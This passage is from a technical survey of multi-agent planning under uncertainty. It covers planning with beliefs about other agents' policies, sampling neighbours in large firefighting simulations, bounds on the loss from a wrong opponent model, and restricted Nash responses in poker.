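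Schwartz and colleagues preserve the correlation by drawing one policy at the start of each simulation and keeping it. A program can also draw each action from the average if it updates the weights within the simulation as j acts. In the example, j would open a door on its first move with probability 0.75. The simulation would then give all the weight to the policy that always opens doors, so j would be certain to open another. Katt and colleagues prove that, in Bayes-adaptive POMDPs, sampling one model at the start likewise leads to the same solution as using the expected model and updating the counts along the way.

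Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, set out the alternatives for games in which i sees the state and everyone's actions, and only the others' policies are hidden. If $b$ is i's belief about those policies, the value of the full plan is

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a_i}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma\,V(s',b')\,\big]$$

The expectation averages over j's policy, j's action and the next state, and $b'$ is i's belief after seeing j's action. A planner that averages uses $b$ instead of $b'$, which amounts to assuming that i will never learn more about j. It can update $b$ after each real move and plan again, but each new plan rests on the same assumption. Another shortcut, QMDP, computes the value of each action against each candidate separately and averages these values. This amounts to assuming that i will know j's policy from the next move on.

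### Acting in order to learn

With either shortcut, i has no reason to give up reward to learn about j. If i averages, it ignores what it could learn, and if it uses QMDP, it expects to learn j's policy whatever it does.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs and discount factor as before, shows what this can cost. Suppose i thinks that j always cooperates, with probability 0.2, or plays Tit-for-Tat, with probability 0.8. Again, i cannot tell the candidates apart as long as it cooperates. If i defects once and then cooperates, j's next move reveals its policy. Agent i can then defect forever against an unconditional cooperator, or go back to cooperating with Tit-for-Tat. The three ways of planning value i's first move as follows:

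| How i plans | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| with an averaged j | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| QMDP | 33.6 | 33.4 |
| with the whole belief | 32.8 | 33.1 |

Only the plan based on the whole belief tests j. The test lowers i's score against Tit-for-Tat slightly, from 30 to 29.3, but raises its score against an unconditional cooperator from 30 to 48.2. With either of the other methods, i cooperates in every round and scores 30 whoever j is. Updating i's belief between rounds does not help in those cases, because i never sees anything that would change it.

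Hoang and Low compute what they call Bayes-optimal plans, which are plans over the whole belief, for an agent i that sees the other agent's actions. Solving the value equation exactly is impractical because the number of functions needed to describe the solution grows doubly exponentially with the length of the plan. They therefore solve it only for a sample of beliefs that i could reach, and do most of this computation before the game.

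A near miss between two driverless cars at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge inspired Hoang and Low's main test. A car has to cross an intersection that another car is approaching. The first car sees the other's position and speed but does not know four traits of its driver: acceleration, braking, reaction time and imperfection. The reward is 50 for crossing, with a penalty of 250 for a collision and 1 for each step. Against 100 drivers with random traits, Hoang and Low's car always did better than a car that assumed average traits. It closed about half the gap between that car and one that knew the traits from the start. The rest of the gap remained mainly because the car drove slowly until it had seen enough of the other driver.

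The car that assumed average traits never updated its estimate, so this test can't show how much of the benefit came from planning to learn and how much came simply from learning. Another learner also did worse, but it was at a further disadvantage because it kept separate counts for each situation instead of inferring the four traits.

The planning is easier to see in a smaller game. Two agents start at one end of a chain of five positions and each choose A or B. They move forward if both choose A, return to the start if both choose B, and otherwise stay where they are. Choosing A together at the far end gives a reward of 10, and choosing B together anywhere but at the start gives a reward of 2. Hoang and Low's agent kept choosing B until it knew enough about its partner to judge that moving forward was worth the risk. Against 100 random partners, it received clearly more reward than three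 other learning methods. It also did best in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that reacted to the previous round.

Sometimes i learns about j no matter what i does, and a planner that averages can then do just as well. Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners on grids where i had to reach its goal without hitting other agents, whose goals i did not know. The table gives average route lengths on an 8 by 8 map with one other agent, j, which mostly headed for j's own goal. They counted a collision as a route of the longest permitted length.

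| How i planned | Steps |
|---|---|
| once, with its initial belief | 6.62 |
| again after every move, with an updated belief | 4.76 |
| by tree search that also updated the belief inside each simulated future | 4.74 |

Updating the belief between moves helped a lot, but updating it within the search made no real difference, probably because the other agent's steps reveal its goal without i having to do anything to find it out.

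With 50 agents, none of the planners could search deeply, because five possible moves per agent gave about $9 \times 10^{34}$ joint actions. The best tree search took 119 steps on average, whereas a simple rule took 75. The rule was to avoid any move that could cause an immediate collision and otherwise take the shortest route, going around agents that had stopped.

### Counting actions instead of naming agents

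In many problems it matters only how many agents take each action, and i can ignore which ones they are. A fire shrinks at the same rate whichever ten firefighters spray it. Agent i can then plan with configurations. A configuration is a list of counts, one for each action. For $n$ agents with $m$ actions each, the numbers of joint actions and configurations are

$$m^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

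With 50 agents and three actions, there are about $7 \times 10^{23}$ joint actions but only 1,326 configurations. If some agents are more effective than others, as helicopters are more effective than firefighters on the ground, agent $i$ needs separate counts for each kind.

Agent i still needs a probability for each configuration, because the expected counts can be misleading. Suppose a fire shrinks only if at least 10 agents fight it, and each of 20 agents will fight it with probability 0.45. The probability that at least 10 agents fight it is 0.41, but the expected number is 9, so a planner that used only the expected number would predict that the fire will not shrink.

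### Modelling a sample of the agents

*Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) combines configurations with tree search. The agents are firefighters who cannot communicate and who sometimes leave to refill their tanks, so i has to predict which neighbours are present as well as what they do. Recording the presence of each of 40 neighbours in the world state would multiply the number of possible states by about a trillion, so the method makes presence part of each neighbour's model instead. To predict a neighbour's choice, i solves a simplified version of the neighbour's problem in which the neighbour can see the whole state.

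Simulating every neighbour at every step would still be slow. Eck and colleagues borrow a solution from opinion polls, in which i models some of its neighbours and assumes that the rest behave in the same proportions. If i has $N$ neighbours of one kind and wants the estimated share taking an action to be within $e$ of the true share, it must model at least

$$n \ge \frac{N k^2}{N - 1 + k^2}, \qquad k = \frac{t}{2e}$$

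of them. Here $t$ depends on the confidence required, and is slightly above 2 for 95 per cent. With 50 neighbours, i needs to model 34 for an error of at most 0.1, or 18 for an error of at most 0.2. For an error of 0.1, about 100 are enough however large the group is.

The guarantee covers only the error from sampling. If i's models are wrong, using more of them will not correct the estimate. The formula also assumes that every neighbour is equally likely to be in the sample. Eck and colleagues instead favour neighbours with more available actions, because they expect these neighbours to be the most influential and the hardest to predict.

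If $\hat p_a$ is the share of modelled neighbours taking action $a$, the estimated probability of a configuration with counts $C(a)$ is given by the multinomial distribution:

$$P(C) = N!\,\prod_a \frac{\hat p_a^{\,C(a)}}{C(a)!}$$

For example, if i models 10 of 20 neighbours and predicts that four of them will fight a fire, the estimated share is 0.4, and the probability that at least 10 of the 20 will fight it is 0.24.

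The search algorithm works like POMCP, with these steps added to each simulated move:

1. Draw an action for each modelled neighbour from its policy.
2. Work out the share of modelled neighbours taking each action.
3. Draw an action for every neighbour from these shares, and count them to get a configuration.
4. Feed i's action and the configuration to the simulator, which also decides which modelled neighbours leave or return.

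Eck and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward that i can lose by extrapolating from a sample. Let $\epsilon$ be the error in the probability of a configuration, $|\mathcal C|$ the number of configurations, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $|\Omega_i|$ the number of observations that i can make. Over $k$ steps, the loss is at most

$$2\,\epsilon\,|\mathcal C|\,R_{\max}\left[\gamma^{k-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{3\gamma\,|\Omega_i|}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]$$

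The limit shrinks in proportion to the error, but it is very loose. With 15,256 configurations (the fewest in any of the experiments), a largest reward of 60, three observations and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 1.5 billion times $\epsilon$. An agent earning 60 at every step would collect a discounted total of 600, so the limit is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0000004.

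Eck and colleagues tested a new planner that uses sampling in five simulated firefighting set-ups, with 40 to 50 agents and up to $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ joint actions. Putting out a small, large or huge fire took at least 10, 20 or 30 agents and earned a shared reward of 20, 40 or 60. An agent lost 100 points if it fought a fire that did not exist or tried to fight one with an empty tank. An older planner had failed to produce a usable policy after almost a week on a version with only ten agents. The sampling planner ran for 5 seconds, or 20 in the most complex set-up. It earned more than a planner that assumed full observability in four set-ups and about as much in the fifth.

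Modelling fewer neighbours raised the rewards in four of the five set-ups. Each simulation took less time, so the program could run more of them within the time limit, and its estimated values became more accurate. If nearly all the time goes into simulating neighbours, modelling 18 instead of 49 allows 2.7 times as many simulations, which reduces the random error in the values by about 40 per cent. In the simplest set-up, with one shared fire and one kind of agent, the program had time for enough simulations even when it modelled everyone, so a smaller sample only made the predictions worse, and rewards fell.

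In one of the four set-ups, sampling also helped for a different reason. The fires were arranged so symmetrically that agents had trouble choosing between them. Modelling only some neighbours made the agents' estimates slightly lopsided, which drew them towards the same fire and increased their reward.

### Beliefs about others inside a learner

Tree search computes a new plan at every move. In *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021), agents instead learn a policy by trial and error. The test game models a company in which each employee can act selfishly, for the group, or in a way that balances the two. Selfish actions pay the employee more but damage the company's finances if too many employees choose them. Employees get only a rough indication of the company's finances and a noisy private signal of what the others have done.

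The learner has two neural networks. The actor chooses i's actions, and the critic estimates their value to train the actor. Since an action's value depends on what the others do, He and colleagues add a belief filter to the critic. For each other agent, the filter keeps weights on a list of candidate policies and updates them from i's signals. It then draws a policy for each agent, uses it to predict the agent's action, and gives the resulting configuration to the critic. The estimates affect what the actor learns, but the actor needs only i's observations to choose an action.

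Updating the weights requires the probability of each configuration. The filter computes these probabilities by adding one agent at a time. Suppose two colleagues act selfishly with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. The number of selfish actions is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.32, 0.56 and 0.12. After adding a third colleague who acts selfishly with probability 0.5, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 selfish actions are 0.16, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.06. The computation time grows polynomially with the number of agents, whereas the time to list all joint actions would grow exponentially.

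He and colleagues compare configurations with the mean-field method of Yang and colleagues, which replaces the actions of i's neighbours with their average. That method treats the value of a joint action as a sum of interactions between pairs of neighbours. In an example with four employees linked in a diamond, planning by pairs earns a total reward of 12, for instance when one employee acts selfishly and three act for the group. Planning with the average action of each employee's neighbours also earns 12. The best joint action earns 13, with one employee acting selfishly, one balancing and two acting for the group. The planner misses it because the group's reward depends on all four employees, and each pairwise interaction covers only two.

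The losses were much larger in the experiments with 27 to 100 agents. The table shows the value of the learned policies for different networks of neighbours:

| Agents | Configurations, any network | Average, everyone linked | Average, circle | Average, lattice | Average, star | Average, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3,180 | 3,180 | 2,700 | 2,820 | 1,740 | 1,620 |
| 100 | 11,910 | 11,910 | 9,960 | 9,450 | 6,120 | 6,000 |

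When all the agents were linked, averaging lost no information, because the average of all the others' actions is the configuration divided by the number of agents. In the other networks, i averaged only over its neighbours, although its reward depended on every agent. These results are therefore evidence against leaving out agents that matter, and they do not show that averaging the actions of a whole group is harmful. Averaging also reduced the number of training episodes needed by about 43 per cent on average.

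## How much does a wrong estimate cost?

All of these planners treat i's estimate of j's behaviour as correct. If the estimate is wrong, i may misjudge the value of its plan and may choose a worse plan than it could have.

The creak example shows both effects. Agent i believes "tiger left" with probability 0.85 and has two steps left. It expects j to open the left door, listen or open the right door with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but the true probabilities are 0.009, 0.966 and 0.025. The estimation error, in total variation, is 0.166. Agent i expects to earn 2.09 points from its plan but earns 2.97 on average, so it underestimates the plan by 0.88 points. With the true probabilities, it would have found a plan worth 3.43, so the wrong estimate loses it 0.46 points.

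### A limit on the loss

We can bound both amounts without knowing the details of the game. We assume that, whatever has happened so far, i's estimate of j's next action distribution is within total variation distance $e$ of the truth. We also assume that i's reward at each step lies between 0 and $R$, and that i knows everything else about the game. We then fix a plan for i and imagine running the real game alongside i's model of it.

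1. If two action distributions differ by $e$, we can draw an action from each in such a way that the two actions are the same with probability at least $1-e$.
2. As long as j's actions agree in both games, we can let chance events agree too. Counting steps from 0, the games are still identical after j's action at step $t$ with probability at least $(1-e)^{t+1}$, which is at least $1-(t+1)e$.
3. While the games are identical, i earns the same in both. After they separate, its rewards at any step differ by at most $R$. The expected rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $(t+1)eR$.
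4. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (t+1)\,eR \;=\; \frac{eR}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the true value of plan $\pi$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ is its value according to i's model.

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best plan and $\hat\pi$ the plan that i chooses. Agent i chose $\hat\pi$ because its model rates that plan at least as highly as $\pi^*$. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which i underrates $\pi^*$ plus the amount by which it overrates $\hat\pi$:

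$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2eR}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Step 2 replaced $(1-e)^{t+1}$ with a simpler expression. Keeping the exact term gives a tighter limit on the misjudgement, $eR/\big((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma e)\big)$. The table compares the resulting limits on the loss for $R=1$.

| $\gamma$ | $e$ | Most that i could earn in total | Simple limit on the loss | Sharper limit |
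|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 20 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 40 | 20.5 |

In the first row, i is sure to get within 2 points of the best plan. In the last row, both limits exceed the most i could earn, so neither limit rules out any possible loss.

In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved a result of the same form, known as the simulation lemma, for a single agent with an imperfect model of its world. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the lemma's limit also grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a version that nobody can improve, even by a constant factor. Like the sharper limit above, this version less than doubles when the model error doubles.

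In a simple game, agent i earns $R$ at every step until j presses a button that ends the game. If i thinks j will never press it, but j presses it with probability $e$ at each step, i's misjudgement equals the sharper limit. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=0.01$, i expects 10 points but gets 9.08 on average.

The limit is this high because it is based on the worst case, in which a single unexpected action by j ruins everything that follows. In the tiger game, the damage ends when the tiger is next placed at random. Rewards there range from −100 to 10, so $R=110$. In the two-step example, only j's first action can affect i's payoff, and the same argument gives limits of 18 points on i's error in valuing its plan and 37 points on its loss. The actual error was 0.88 points, and the actual loss was 0.46.

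The argument still holds under partial observability, because i's plan can be any rule based on what i has perceived, even one that uses badly computed beliefs. But the estimate must be accurate given j's own history, or at least given the hidden state, so getting the overall frequency of j's actions right is not enough.

### From training loss to value

Nobody can measure $e$ directly for a neural network that predicts j. But the network's log loss exceeds the best possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which Pinsker's inequality turns into a limit on total variation:

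$$e \;\le\; \sqrt{D/2}$$

The network from the earlier example should predict listening with probability 0.661 and each door with probability 0.170. If it predicts 0.80 and 0.10 instead, $D$ is 0.053, so the error is at most 0.16 by Pinsker's inequality, and the true error is 0.14. For the overconfident prediction of 0.98 and 0.01, the limit is 0.59 and the true error is 0.32.

Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small error requires the network's average log loss to be very close to the best possible value. For $e=0.01$, the gap can be at most 0.0002. The best possible value is about 0.875 in this example, but in practice nobody knows it, because it depends on how random j's actions are.

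Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the whole history, gives a tighter limit than applying it at every step and adding up the errors. Divergences add up over a sequence of actions, so if $D$ is the most that the prediction can diverge after any history, the predicted and true distributions over histories of $t+1$ steps diverge by at most $(t+1)D$. The inequality then limits the total variation between them to $\sqrt{(t+1)D/2}$. This limit grows with the square root of time, whereas the one in the first argument grows in proportion to time. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $D=0.0002$, the limit on the loss falls from 2 points to 0.57. For $\gamma=0.95$ and $D=0.005$, it falls from 40, which is meaningless because the loss can't exceed 20, to 8. The limit improves because bounding the divergence is a stronger assumption than bounding $e$. It rules out, for instance, a prediction that gives zero probability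 to an action j sometimes takes.

A harder problem is that these limits require a small error after every history, whereas training measures the average error over the histories in the training data. The average is sometimes enough, because the value of i's plan depends only on histories that can occur when i follows it, and rare ones have little effect, as in Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's maze.

But i may have collected its data while following a different policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the simulation lemma for this case. It uses the average error under that earlier policy and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from it.

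Even if i's estimates are perfect on average over its own experience, that does not limit the loss, because i must also evaluate the plans it rejects, such as defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Published limits

Several papers derive limits of this kind specifically for models of other agents. Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Variational Stochastic Games*, consider players who all see the state. Each player's objective includes a bonus for acting unpredictably and a penalty for the divergence between its model of the others and their real policies. If this divergence is below $\epsilon$ in every state, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and i has $|A_i|$ actions, the error in the value of any action is at most

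$$\frac{2\,(1+\ln|A_i|)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2}}+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With three actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.0002$, this is 4.2. The argument above would give 2 for the same range of rewards. Nearly all of the difference comes from the bonus, which increases how much can be gained or lost.

The divergence in this formula runs from the model to the truth, while log loss measures the divergence from the truth to the model. The two can be very different. Suppose that j always listens and i's model gives opening each door a probability of 0.01. The log loss is only 0.02 above its minimum, but the divergence in Zhao and Zhang's formula is infinite because the model gives positive probability to actions that j never takes. Pinsker's inequality holds in either direction, so a low log loss still limits $e$, but it is not enough to satisfy their condition.

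Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, study an agent that learns from simulations of $k$ steps, each starting from a situation it has really been in. It sees the state and the others' past actions. The part of their limit that comes from the opponent models is proportional to

$$(k+1)\sum_{j} e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the estimation error for opponent $j$. The errors of separate opponents add up, so one badly modelled opponent can spoil a simulation in which all the others are accurate. The agent therefore simulates such an opponent for fewer steps and then asks the real one what it would do. The rest of the limit covers errors in the model of the world and changes in the players' policies since i recorded its starting situations. Shorter simulations reduce the first kind of error but increase the effect of the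 second.

In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) deal with opponents that learn or reason about i. Their agent starts with a model fitted to the opponent's past actions. It then imagines how the opponent would respond to i's policy, how it would respond to i's response, and so on. If one model predicts transitions $\hat M_1$ and another predicts $\hat M_2$, the resulting values differ by at most

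$$\frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat M_1-\hat M_2\big\rVert$$

Here $K$ limits how fast the value can change from one state to a similar one. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears only once in the formula, but $K$ contains the other one if two neighbouring states can differ in value by as much as $R/(1-\gamma)$. Yu and colleagues also show that their bound on the error grows with each level of imagined reasoning. But more levels make it more likely that one of the models resembles the opponent, so the number of levels is a compromise.

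None of these three results covers an agent that has to infer the state. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) covers this case, but its model has only one agent. Agent i can use its results by including j's memory and latest action in the hidden state. An error in j's action distribution is then an error in the transition probabilities.

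| Result | Error that must be small | What i sees | Growth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument above | total variation, after every history | its own observations | square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Zhao and Zhang | divergence from model to truth, in every state | state and others' actions | square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | total variation, summed over opponents | state and others' past actions | proportional to $k+1$ |
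| Yu and colleagues | average difference in predicted transitions | state and others' past actions | $K/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Demirci and colleagues | total variation in transitions and observations | its own observations | depends on how fast the world forgets |

The limit Eck and colleagues proved for configurations also allows for a hidden state, but it was far too loose to be informative in their experiments.

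### How beliefs magnify an error

A wrong estimate distorts only agent i's predictions when i sees the state, but when the state is hidden, i also uses the estimate to interpret its observations. A single observation can then make i's belief much less accurate than the estimate.

Suppose i's belief is correct before j acts. An error of $e$ in j's action distribution moves at most $e$ of the total probability between the possible combinations of hidden situation and observation. If i then makes an observation $o$ that has true probability $p$, it discards all combinations that do not include $o$ and rescales the rest. In the worst case, the whole error is in the part that remains, so the error in the new belief can be as large as

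$$\frac{e}{p}$$

up to the maximum of 1. The creak example shows how much depends on the sound. In each row, i has also heard a second growl from the left. The error in its estimate of j's action was 0.166 before it heard anything.

| With the growl, i hears | True probability of both sounds | Error in belief about what j did | Error in belief about the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| silence | 0.648 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
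| creak from the left | 0.041 | 0.50 | 0.060 |
| creak from the right | 0.047 | 0.37 | 0.045 |

Silence nearly eliminates the error, because it makes listening very likely under either estimate. A creak from the left triples the error. Agent i overestimates the odds that j opened the left door instead of listening by a factor of 13, and Bayes' rule preserves that factor when i hears the creak. Before the creak, the factor has little effect on the total variation, because j is unlikely to have opened the left door under either estimate. The creak makes that action a serious possibility, so the same factor has a much larger effect.

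Total variation is therefore a poor guide to errors about rare actions. Suppose the creaks are much more reliable, so that each wrong sound has probability 0.001, and j never opens a door. Agent i thinks j opens each door with probability 0.005, so $e$ is only 0.01. With one step remaining, i has heard a growl and a creak from the left. The creak is a false alarm and the correct belief is 0.970, but i's belief is 0.877. As a result, i listens when it should open the right door, and loses 7.7 points.

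This is consistent with the limit on the loss, because the observations that magnify errors most are rare. In the last example, a misleading creak accompanies a second growl from the left about once in 670 rounds, so the expected loss before i hears anything is about 0.01. More generally, one update adds at most $2e$ to the average belief error over all the observations i might make, weighted by their true probabilities. Demirci and colleagues prove a result of this kind for much more general problems. They compare two agents that both use a plan made for the wrong model. One computes its beliefs correctly, and the other uses the wrong model for those too. The wrong belief updates add terms to the limit on the loss, but these are of the same order as the terms for the wrong plan.

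No observation can correct an estimate of exactly zero, and some theorems don't cover such estimates. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), which studies agents whose observations may have missing parts, bounds the difference in value between two models whose probabilities differ slightly, but only if both models give nonzero probability to the same events.

### Whether later observations correct the belief

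It depends on whether the error was in i's starting belief or is in its model. Let $d_t$ be the average error in i's belief at step $t$. Under suitable conditions, Demirci and colleagues show that

$$d_{t+1} \;\le\; K\,d_t + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error that one wrong belief update adds, and is zero if i's model is correct. (This $K$ is a different constant from the one in Yu and colleagues' formula.) If $K$ is below 1, an error in the starting belief fades geometrically. A wrong model keeps adding new errors, so the limit on the average belief error settles at $\epsilon/(1-K)$ and does not reach zero.

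In one form of the condition, $K=(1-\delta_T)(3-2\delta_Q)$, where $\delta_T$ measures how much the possible next states overlap for different current states, and $\delta_Q$ measures how much the observations overlap for different states. Suppose i only listens, ignores the creaks and treats j as noise. The growls then give $\delta_Q = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3$. $\delta_T$ equals the probability that j opens a door, because the tiger's old position stops affecting its next one only when j does so.

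For the restless player, who opens a door 60 per cent of the time, $K$ is 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96, so the theorem guarantees that errors in the starting belief fade. For the quiet player, who opens one 20 per cent of the time, $K$ is 1.92 and the theorem gives no guarantee, but the errors still fade. If i starts with a belief of 0.85 when it should be 0.5, one more growl reduces the average error from 0.35 to 0.17. The condition $K < 1$ is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It is also strict, because j would have to open doors in more than 58 per cent of rounds to meet it.

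The guarantee for a wrong model is also weak for the restless player. An estimation error of 0.01 adds at most 0.02 to the belief error at each step, so the long-run limit on the belief error is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5.

In a world that changes often, errors fade quickly, but so does useful evidence. When j keeps opening doors, i soon forgets a mistaken belief about the tiger, but it can never become very sure where the tiger is. If i opens a door itself, any error in its belief about the tiger's position disappears at once. But its mistaken estimate of j's habits remains, so it will misinterpret the next creak in the same way.

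Forgetting also limits how long one mistake can affect rewards. If $K$ is below 1 for both the real world and i's model, Demirci and colleagues' limit on the loss grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and its other factors have the form $1/(1-\gamma K)$. For $\gamma=0.95$ and $K=0.5$, such a factor is 1.9, compared with 20 for $1/(1-\gamma)$. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, a wrong starting belief then does not lower that average, whereas a wrong model can lower it permanently.

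*Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting* (2024) uses a result by De Castro, Gassiat and Le Corff to bound a learning agent's belief error in terms of the error in its estimated transition probabilities. If j's policy is part of those transitions, better estimates of j's action probabilities make i's beliefs more accurate, provided i knows how reliable its observations are.

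### Thresholds and uneven losses

A wrong belief costs nothing unless it changes what i does. With one step left in the tiger game, if the correct belief in "tiger left" is $p$ and i ends up on the wrong side of the 0.9 threshold for opening the right door, it loses

$$110\,\lvert p-0.9\rvert$$

compared with the better of listening and opening that door. The size of i's own error does not appear in the formula. It matters only for whether i crosses the threshold.

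This makes losses uneven. In the earlier example of the growl and creak from the left, with Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's payoffs, suppose agent i uses the estimates 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 when the true probabilities are 0.009, 0.966 and 0.025. It listens when it should have opened the right door, and loses about 6.2 points. If the truth and the estimate are swapped, it opens the right door when it should have listened, and loses only about 0.4 points. The estimation error is 0.166 in both cases, but the first loss is nearly 15 times as large as the second.

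The next table gives the cost of each choice after these sounds, for a player who opens both doors equally often.

| True probability that j opens a door | Correct belief in "tiger left" | Cost of listening | Cost of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.940 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.920 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.896 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.866 | 0 | 3.7 |
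| 1 | 0.850 | 0 | 5.5 |

An agent that estimates the probability at 0.3 when it is really 0.9 is off by 0.6 but loses nothing, because it listens either way. If it estimates 0.2 when the true probability is 0.1, it is off by only 0.1 but loses 2.2 points. Close to the threshold, even a tiny error can change the decision, but the loss is small because the two actions are almost equally good there. A large loss occurs only when the correct belief is far from the threshold and the error is large enough, or magnified enough, to move i's belief across it.

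For this reason, the average loss often shrinks faster than the estimation error. If i's correct beliefs are spread smoothly around the threshold, halving its belief error roughly halves both the chance of a wrong decision and the average loss from one, so the expected loss falls to about a quarter. In the two-step game, i can hear only six combinations of sounds, so it can end up with only six beliefs. None of the correct beliefs is exactly at the threshold, so a small enough error causes no loss. The general limits don't reflect this because they must hold even in the worst possible game.

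We can also ask how large an error a decision can tolerate. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does this for errors in an agent's model of its observations. It looks for the largest error at which a policy is still guaranteed to achieve a required reward, and reduces the problem to a search over a single number. For i's estimate of j, we can read the answer from the table. If i thinks j opens a door 5 per cent of the time, i opens the right door. This remains the best choice until the true figure reaches 18 per cent, so the estimate can be 13 percentage points too low without doing any harm.

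Uneven losses also occur in practical problems. *Performance trade-offs in cyber-physical control applications with multi-connectivity* (2021) tests a controller that has several communication links, each alternating between good and bad periods. The researchers changed one switching probability in the controller's model by a small percentage and adjusted another to keep the long-run share of good periods the same. With a correct model, the POMDP planner's reward was about 0.1 per cent below that of the best policy for an agent that sees the state. An error of −2 per cent raised the shortfall to about 0.4 per cent, while an error of +2 per cent caused a high loss.

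## How can a plan be protected against a wrong estimate?

A wrong estimate can harm i more when j can exploit it. In the tiger game, j gains nothing by harming i, but in a two-player zero-sum game i's loss is j's gain, so j benefits from finding the situations in which i's plan fails.

Let $v_i$ be what i earns on average when both players follow an equilibrium, and $u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$ what i earns when the players use strategies $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$. The exploitability of i's strategy is the most that it can fall short of $v_i$:

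$$\mathrm{ex}(\sigma_i) = \max_{\sigma_j}\,\big[v_i - u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)\big]$$

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, but it does not adapt to a weak opponent's mistakes. A best response to the estimated policy does adapt, but it risks a large loss if the estimate is wrong. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, list several ways the estimate can be wrong. The record may be short or noisy, or i's model may leave out the kind of policy j uses. Agent j may also change its play, perhaps because its earlier moves were meant to mislead i.

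Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the risk in two-player Texas Hold'em poker. They estimated the action frequencies of seven poker programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each program. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who always folds loses 750. The response to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other programs tested. The responses to the other six modelled programs all lost to A60, although an equilibrium strategy beats A60 by 93 without any model of it.

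### Assuming that the opponent is partly hostile

Johanson and colleagues' remedy is the restricted Nash response. Agent i assumes that j follows the estimated strategy $m$ with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts i most. It then chooses the strategy that maximises

$$p\,u_i(\sigma_i,m) + (1-p)\,\min_{\sigma_j} u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$$

With $p=1$ this is a best response, and with $p=0$ it is an equilibrium strategy. As an example of what happens in between, suppose i and j play rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and i estimates that j plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

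| i's strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain if the estimate is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| equilibrium ($p$ below 0.67) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| restricted response ($p$ between 0.67 and 0.89) | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| best response ($p$ above 0.89) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.250 | 1 |
| best response in a third of games, otherwise equilibrium | 0.22, 0.56, 0.22 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

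The restricted response keeps two thirds of the possible gain at a third of the risk. Randomizing between the best response and the equilibrium at the same risk earns half as much. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less earns more against the estimate than the restricted response. This follows from the formula, because a strategy that earned more against $m$ without a worse minimum would have scored higher.

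In the poker experiment, $p$ was chosen for each program so that the exploitability was about 100. The averages below cover all eight opponents, including the one i had modelled.

| Modelled program | Best response: against it | Best response: average | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
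| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

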